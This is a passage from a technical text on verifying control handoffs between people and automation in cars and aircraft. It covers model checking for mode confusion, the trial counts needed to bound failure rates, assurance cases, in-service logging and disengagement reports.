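A demonstration like the harbour run shows that a handoff can work, but a designer also needs to know when it fails and how often. A computer search through a model of the system can find the conditions under which it fails. Trials with people can give a rough estimate of the failure rate, and only records from service can show whether the actual rate matches that estimate.

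### Searching for mode confusion

Model checking examines every state that a modelled system can reach. To look for mode confusion, an analyst writes one set of rules for how the machine changes mode and another for how the operator believes it changes mode. A program runs both sets together through every possible sequence of events. If the actual mode and the believed mode differ, the program prints the events that led to the mismatch.

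Take a simplified car with three modes: manual driving, cruise control only, and full assistance, in which the car also steers. It has three rules:

- Pressing a button switches to full assistance.
- Braking switches to manual.
- A firm push on the wheel during full assistance switches off the steering but leaves the cruise control on.

Suppose the driver knows about the button and the brake but thinks a push on the wheel changes nothing. Three modes and three beliefs make nine possible joint states. Starting from manual driving with a correct belief, the search reaches only three of them.

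| Car's mode / driver's belief | Button | Push on the wheel | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual / manual | Full / full | No change | No change |
| Full / full | No change | Cruise only / full | Manual / manual |
| Cruise only / full | Full / full | No change | Manual / manual |

In the last of these states, the driver thinks the car is steering, but neither the driver nor the car is. Two events lead to this state, a button press and then a push. NHTSA found this accidental override in 111 crashes, and the search finds it before anyone builds the car.

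The designer can change what a push does and run the search again. The designer can also usefully try a second driver, one who thinks a push returns full control.

| What a push on the wheel does | Driver thinks it changes nothing | Driver thinks it returns full control |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off the steering only | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Switches off everything | Mismatch | Agreement |
| Suspends the steering, then resumes it | Agreement | Mismatch |

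None of the three designs suits both drivers, so the car has to show clearly what a push has done. Some mismatches are more dangerous than others, although the search treats them all alike. Suspending the steering is probably the safest choice, because its one mismatch leaves both the driver and the car steering, rather than neither.

### The autopilot that didn't level off

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this method to an incident from a NASA study of 22 airline crews in flight simulators. A captain in a simulated MD-88 airliner had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude, which armed "capture", the autopilot function that stops the climb there.

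As the aircraft neared its target altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture, which it no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with no altitude limit. The only sign that capture was off was a blank window on a display. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. In effect, the job of stopping the climb had passed from the autopilot to the captain without notice.

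Rushby's model leaves out speeds and altitudes. In it, the autopilot has four modes, capture is either armed or not, and the pilot has a single belief about whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. The program took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that had surprised the captain.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by studying a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. When Rushby tried their repair, the program found a new mismatch, in which a pilot who pressed the button to hold the current altitude on the way up would disarm capture without knowing it. After he corrected that, the program found another, in which pressing the capture button again during levelling-off seemed to cancel the capture, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Once the model ignored the button during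 levelling-off, the search found no more mismatches.

Rushby says he doesn't know how closely his model matches the real autopilot, so the later surprises may never have existed in an aircraft. Leveson and Palmer had also warned that their repair might conflict with other goals. Still, the example is good evidence that repairing one handoff can break another and that checking again takes very little effort.

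Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment, and this produced many mismatches. He then added a light that showed whether capture was armed, and a pilot who read it before every action. This pilot's belief was correct after each of her actions.

However, the model treats reading the light and acting on it as a single instant. The real captain moved his dial a tenth of a second after the mode changed, which is too soon to react to any light, so the light alone would probably not have helped him.

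### Displays, games and safe distances

In 2002, Degani and Heymann published a related method in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*. It models the display and the training material as well as the machine, and tests whether they give the operator enough information for a particular task. It looks for three kinds of fault:

- The operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another.
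- The machine can change in a way that the operator has no reason to expect.
- The operator expects a change that the machine won't make.

This method can show that a display makes correct use impossible. Suppose a dashboard shows the same symbol for cruise control and for full assistance, but letting go of the wheel is safe in only one mode. A driver who has only the symbol cannot tell whether it is safe to let go, regardless of training. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found an autopilot then in use whose display left pilots unable to predict the effects of some actions.

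Newer work can generate a handoff rule instead of checking one. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025; HCPS are systems that combine people, software and machinery) treats driving as a game in which the driver and the traffic may do anything their models allow. The automation can take over the acceleration or prompt the driver to reassess the situation. A program then works out a rule for when to step in that meets the automation's safety objective whatever the driver and traffic do within those models. This guarantee is only as reliable as the driver model, which the method learns from a computer model of human thinking.

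Other methods check whether there is still room for a handoff. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes reachability analysis, which calculates the states a vehicle could get into, or the states from which it can still avoid a collision. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the car travels another 75 metres before braking. If the car alerts the driver to take over less than 123 metres from an obstacle, that driver can't stop in time, even if they understand perfectly who is in control.

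### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the operator in the model. In the three-mode example, a car that switches everything off passes the check for a driver who expects full control, but the designer can't infer from that result whether it would pass for the other driver. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that extracting an accurate mental model from an operator is still a challenge. Rushby acknowledges that his approach covers a small fragment of how people think. It can't detect problems caused by overloaded attention or by difficulty remembering the right model.

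He replies that the aim is to find bad designs, not to describe any particular pilot. A plausible belief, such as one taken from a manual, is enough to reveal a trap. This is a good defence of using model checking to find faults, but not of using it to show that none are left.

Analysts can reduce the problem by checking several operators. Rushby suggests checking the mental model that suits one aircraft against another aircraft, to find out what pilots need to relearn when they switch. The Nogales pilot had mostly flown the Predator A, whose console had no condition lever, so this kind of check would probably have flagged the lever.

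The model can also be wrong about the machine. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a system that uses machine learning to detect the edge of its operating domain will make errors. A model that assumes such a car always requests a takeover at that edge is therefore wrong. Analysts can add a missed detection to the model and see what happens next, but engineers have to test the system to find out how often detection fails.

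*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of rules for self-driving cars, similarly uses proof to cover every situation in the model and tests to provide evidence that the model behaves as expected. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with simulation to look for automation surprises early in the design of an aircraft.

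### Simulators, tracks and roads

Simulators are the best place to learn how people respond to failures because researchers can give every participant the same dangerous handoff and repeat it as often as they like. Their weaknesses are that participants face no real danger and that the simulated car's sensors may work better than real ones.

A test track adds real steering, brakes and sensors. Engineers can measure how quickly the steering motor releases the wheel, or whether a dirty camera delays the takeover request. But the hazards are usually foam or cardboard, and a driver on a closed track knows something is about to happen.

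Road tests add the boredom and surprises of ordinary trips. The National Academies call roads an "open world", in which a system will meet new kinds of objects even inside its operating domain. Road tests are therefore the best way to learn which handoffs occur and how often. But testers can't responsibly stage a critical failure in traffic, and the driver is often a trained test driver.

Testers can repeat some of the safer simulator handoffs on a track. If people respond the same way in both settings, testers have more reason to trust the simulator for handoffs that are too dangerous to repeat there.

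### Why 3,000 trials?

Suppose a designer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 handoffs fail. If each handoff fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials, so 1,000 trials without a failure are only weak evidence that the rate is lower.

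For 95 percent confidence, the clean record has to be long enough that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

ln 0.05 is close to −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3/*p*. For *p* = 0.001, one failure raises the requirement from about 3,000 trials to 4,700, and two failures raise it to 6,300. If the designer fixes the cause of a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

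Few experiments with people come near this. In Van Dintel's comparison of shared and traded control, one of the larger driving experiments, 30 people each made ten takeovers with each method, for a total of 300 per method. Even if nobody had crashed, 300 takeovers could show only that fewer than 1 in 100 fail.

The takeovers weren't independent either, because someone who responds slowly once will probably do so again. A common correction multiplies the required number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. With ten takeovers each and a correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative figure), the multiplier is 2.8, so the designer needs about 8,400 takeovers from about 840 people.

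Even this is too few people for rare handoffs, because a participant is well practised by the tenth takeover. Only each person's first takeover counts, so the test needs about 3,000 people. If each of them rides for an hour before the request, one simulator running 40 hours a week would take 75 weeks to test one kind of handoff in one version of the software.

Small studies are much better at showing that a handoff is bad than at showing that it is safe. Anthropic showed one dangerous command to each of 1,053 testers, which is about a third of the number needed here but was enough to show that people miss most such commands. If ten people fail in a trial of 30, that is enough reason to change the design, but if nobody fails, the trial rules out only failure rates above about 10 percent.

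### NASA's work on machines that make safety decisions

Aviation has a particular need for evidence because companies are developing electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities with one pilot or none. In these aircraft, the machine takes over more of the safety decisions from the pilot. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, reviews what it would take to show that such aircraft are safe.

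Standard safety analyses require an analyst to describe how the crew will respond to each failure. In a conventional cockpit, the analyst can often rely on decades of experience, but there is no such experience with a new division of work between pilot and machine. Neogi and colleagues say the industry has no well-established guide to testing these expected responses.

In one of three research projects funded by NASA, a team led by Collins Aerospace studied a pilot working with an autonomous co-pilot. The team wrote down what each part of the system, including the pilot, must do, and used a program to prove that the whole system is safe if every part does its job. It then used a model checker to verify selected safety properties of the co-pilot's software.

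The co-pilot could also learn how large a disagreement between position sensors had to be before the pilot wanted to hear about it. The team proved that the system met its requirements with this learning function included, but the proof doesn't show that the co-pilot learned a sensible threshold. It learned with a scripted pilot, and the threshold it settles on can depend on the starting values.

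A successful proof is no reason for confidence if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario. Researchers at Iowa State University therefore adapted STPA, the hazard analysis used for the inventory, to look for missing scenarios before the proof begins.

An MIT team extended STPA to combinations of commands from several controllers. Analysts can use the extended method to look for gaps and overlaps in authority, and for problems when authority is transferred. The team also reviewed 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that those not yet in service tended to have more of these complex arrangements. The sample wasn't representative, but it suggests that handoffs in new aircraft may be getting harder to analyse.

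The Penn State researchers simulated a day of drone deliveries, with five aircraft, 60 flights and one weak battery. Each agent, human or machine, could check on the others. No arrangement of checks detected the weak battery perfectly, and the results depended on who had which information and when they checked. Neogi and colleagues add that people put off checks when they are busy, and that nobody notices a missed check while everything is going well.

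They also argue that an analyst shouldn't count on the pilot as a safeguard if the pilot would have too little time, awareness or skill to respond. This would rule out many handoffs that designers now rely on. Yet pilots also deal with problems that nobody planned for. In a set of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe, equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent, and in over 45 percent of those cases there was no checklist for the malfunction. Because the set includes only successes, it can't show how often pilots fail, but it does show that removing a handoff to a pilot can remove protection against problems missing from a list of known failures.

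This work provides methods for finding unsafe handoffs and proving properties of designs. It doesn't measure how often real pilots fail to take control safely, so it can't replace the thousands of trials.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends a strict version called Assurance 2.0.

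Suppose the main claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 takeover requests on motorways end with neither the driver nor the car safely in control. It could rest on three smaller claims:

- The car requests a takeover early enough whenever it approaches its limit.
- The car keeps control until the driver has passed the checks.
- If the driver doesn't pass them, the car stops safely.

Model checking could support the claim that the car keeps control, because that depends on the software's logic. The other two claims depend on sensors and traffic, so they need tests. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to guarantee the main one. These three do not, because a driver can pass the checks and still steer into a barrier. The case needs a fourth claim about how well drivers control the car after release, and it is the hardest of the four to support.

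The method also requires people to record their doubts, called defeaters, such as the possibility that everyone in the simulator study had practised that morning. The developer must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby see complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance, and listing doubts is a sensible defence against both.

They also ask how much each piece of evidence should change a prior belief. Suppose an assessor thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200. A run of 500 takeovers without a failure has a 61 percent chance of happening at the lower rate and an 8 percent chance at the higher one. Such a run should lower the assessor's probability of the higher rate from 50 to 12 percent. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate five times the one claimed.

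An assurance case needs to state both how safe the system is and how sure the assessor is of that. If an assessor is 95 percent sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 handoffs fail, but knows nothing about the failure rate if that is wrong, the worst-case failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5 percent. This figure is very pessimistic, but it shows why a strong safety claim needs much more than 95 percent confidence.

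Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its specification. They trace the failures to safety requirements that missed some hazards, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers hadn't dealt with the failure of a single sensor. The Nogales crash fits this pattern because the lever did what its designers intended. For handoffs, this strongly supports spending more effort on the inventory than on proving that the software follows it.

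Where a system includes machine learning that nobody fully understands, they recommend adding a "guard", a simple and well-tested component that checks the system's behaviour. One example is a lockout that blocks the handoff of control until the settings match. Engineers can prove that the lockout works without understanding how the rest of the system reached its decision.

### What to log in service

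A fleet in service soon produces more handoffs than any experiment. If 10,000 cars each make one critical handoff a month, the fleet passes 3,000 handoffs in nine days. To learn from them, the operator has to record every change of controller, including silent ones that happen without a request. George and colleagues point out that analysing crashes misses what happens between driver and automation from moment to moment, so the log should also include handoffs that went well.

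| Measure | How to calculate it | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs per hour | Changes of controller ÷ hours of automated operation | The system reaches its limits more often, or people use it on harder roads |
| Unplanned share | Handoffs not scheduled in advance ÷ all handoffs | The system predicts its limits badly |
| Late acceptances | Acceptances after a set time, such as ten seconds ÷ requests | Drivers aren't ready |
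| Refused or missed requests | Requests with no acceptance ÷ requests | The signal is poor, or the moment is bad |
| Fallbacks used | Fallbacks started ÷ requests | More handoffs fail, or the system has become more cautious |
| Early reversals | Handoffs undone within, say, 30 seconds ÷ all handoffs | People take over by accident, or a threshold is badly placed |

Each record should also include the trigger, the type of road, the software version, and the times of the request, acceptance and release. Without the version, an update that makes handoffs worse can go unnoticed in a long-term average. The same measures work for software agents, where an early reversal could be a command that a user approves and undoes a minute later.

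Operators should decide in advance which results would make them stop. Suppose the failure rate claimed in the assurance case is 1 in 1,000. The chance of three or more failures in the first 500 handoffs is 1.4 percent if that claim is correct, and 88 percent if the true rate is 1 in 100. Stopping at the third failure would catch most systems that are ten times worse than claimed, with few false alarms.

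Some people may get hurt before the third failure, which is a reason to start small. Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing new aircraft first in work where the benefit justifies more risk, such as wildfire fighting or hurricane relief. They also recommend collecting data that could reveal problems before they cause even a near miss. Late acceptances and early reversals are useful data for this because they are much more common than crashes.

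### When a falling count misleads

The number of handoffs can fall because the system is requesting them too late, so a fall isn't always progress. Suppose a car makes 1,000 takeover requests a month with ten seconds' notice. With the takeover times assumed earlier for the time budget, about three drivers would respond too late. An update then makes the car wait until five seconds before its limit. Half the problems now resolve without a handoff, so requests fall to 500, but 8 percent of drivers, or about 40, respond too late.

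The count of handoffs also falls when people use the system less. Dividing by hours of use corrects for this only if people cut their use by the same proportion everywhere. For example, a fleet might drive itself for 5,000 hours on motorways, with 0.1 handoffs an hour, and 5,000 hours in cities, with one an hour, for an average of 0.55. If frustrated drivers cut their city use to 500 hours, the average falls by two thirds, to 0.18, although the system is no better on either kind of road. Separate figures for motorways and cities would show that neither rate had changed.

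A log also leaves out handoffs that should have happened but didn't. A useful sign of a missed handoff is the driver braking hard or swerving suddenly without a prior takeover request. If requests fall while unrequested interventions rise, the system is probably failing to detect when it has reached its limits.

### Disengagement reports

The best-known public records of handoffs are the disengagement reports that companies testing automated cars have filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Companies report a disengagement when the technology fails or the test driver has to take over at once for safety. Each company judges which takeovers were necessary for safety.

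For 2019, Waymo reported 110 disengagements in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200 miles. Baidu reported six in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050. Six events are too few to rank Baidu ahead of Waymo. Baidu's figure is consistent with a true rate from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000, a range that includes Waymo's.

The year before, Baidu had reported one disengagement every 206 miles. Its cars may have improved greatly, but the 88-fold change could also come from easier roads, different test drivers or reporting fewer kinds of disengagement. The totals don't show which explanation is right. Companies also choose where to test, and a mile on a quiet suburban street isn't equivalent to a mile in central San Francisco.

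The wide spread in takeover times that Favarò and colleagues found between manufacturers may also partly reflect different ways of measuring them.

Ranking companies by these reports could also make testing more dangerous. A company that wants to report few takeovers has a reason to let its test drivers wait longer before they intervene, and some of those delays will end in a crash. A better report would list every change of controller with its cause, the type of road and the time the driver had to respond, so that a company would gain nothing from late interventions.
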